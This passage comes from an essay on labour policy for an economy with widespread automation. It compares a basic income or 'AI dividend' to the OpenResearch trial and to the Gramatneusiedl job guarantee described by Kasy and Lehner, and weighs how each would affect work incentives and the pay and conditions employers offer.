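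Taken literally, that would mean the average person stopped working, and employers would have to pay well over $500 to fill even ordinary jobs. But the calculation is unreliable because it goes so far beyond anything researchers have tried. Each increase in the payment might reduce work by less than the one before, or people might keep working until the payment was large enough to retire on and then all stop at once.

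One feature of the trial does carry over. Like the OpenResearch payments, an AI dividend would have no taper.

In the later years of the trial, anyone who quit could expect to find another job, but if automation left few jobs, people might keep the ones they had, even unpleasant ones. The usual objection that a basic income discourages work would also carry less weight in such an economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises that objection but accepts that some form of basic income may become necessary if machines do nearly all the work.

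Many people might also want to work even if they did not need the money. An Austrian programme that Kasy and Lehner describe in their Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief guaranteed jobs to long-term unemployed residents of Gramatneusiedl, and almost everyone who got an offer accepted it. Participants gained income, more social contact and more structure to their days. But they were a small group in one town, and after months without a job they may have been keener to work than people who could retire comfortably.

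Kasy and Lehner argue that a job guarantee also sets a standard for pay and conditions that private employers have to match. If the government offered everyone clean, safe work at a decent wage, a laundry with a filthy washroom would have to clean it up, pay more or buy machines. Employers would face that pressure even if people didn't want to give up work, whereas an income floor might not create it in that case.
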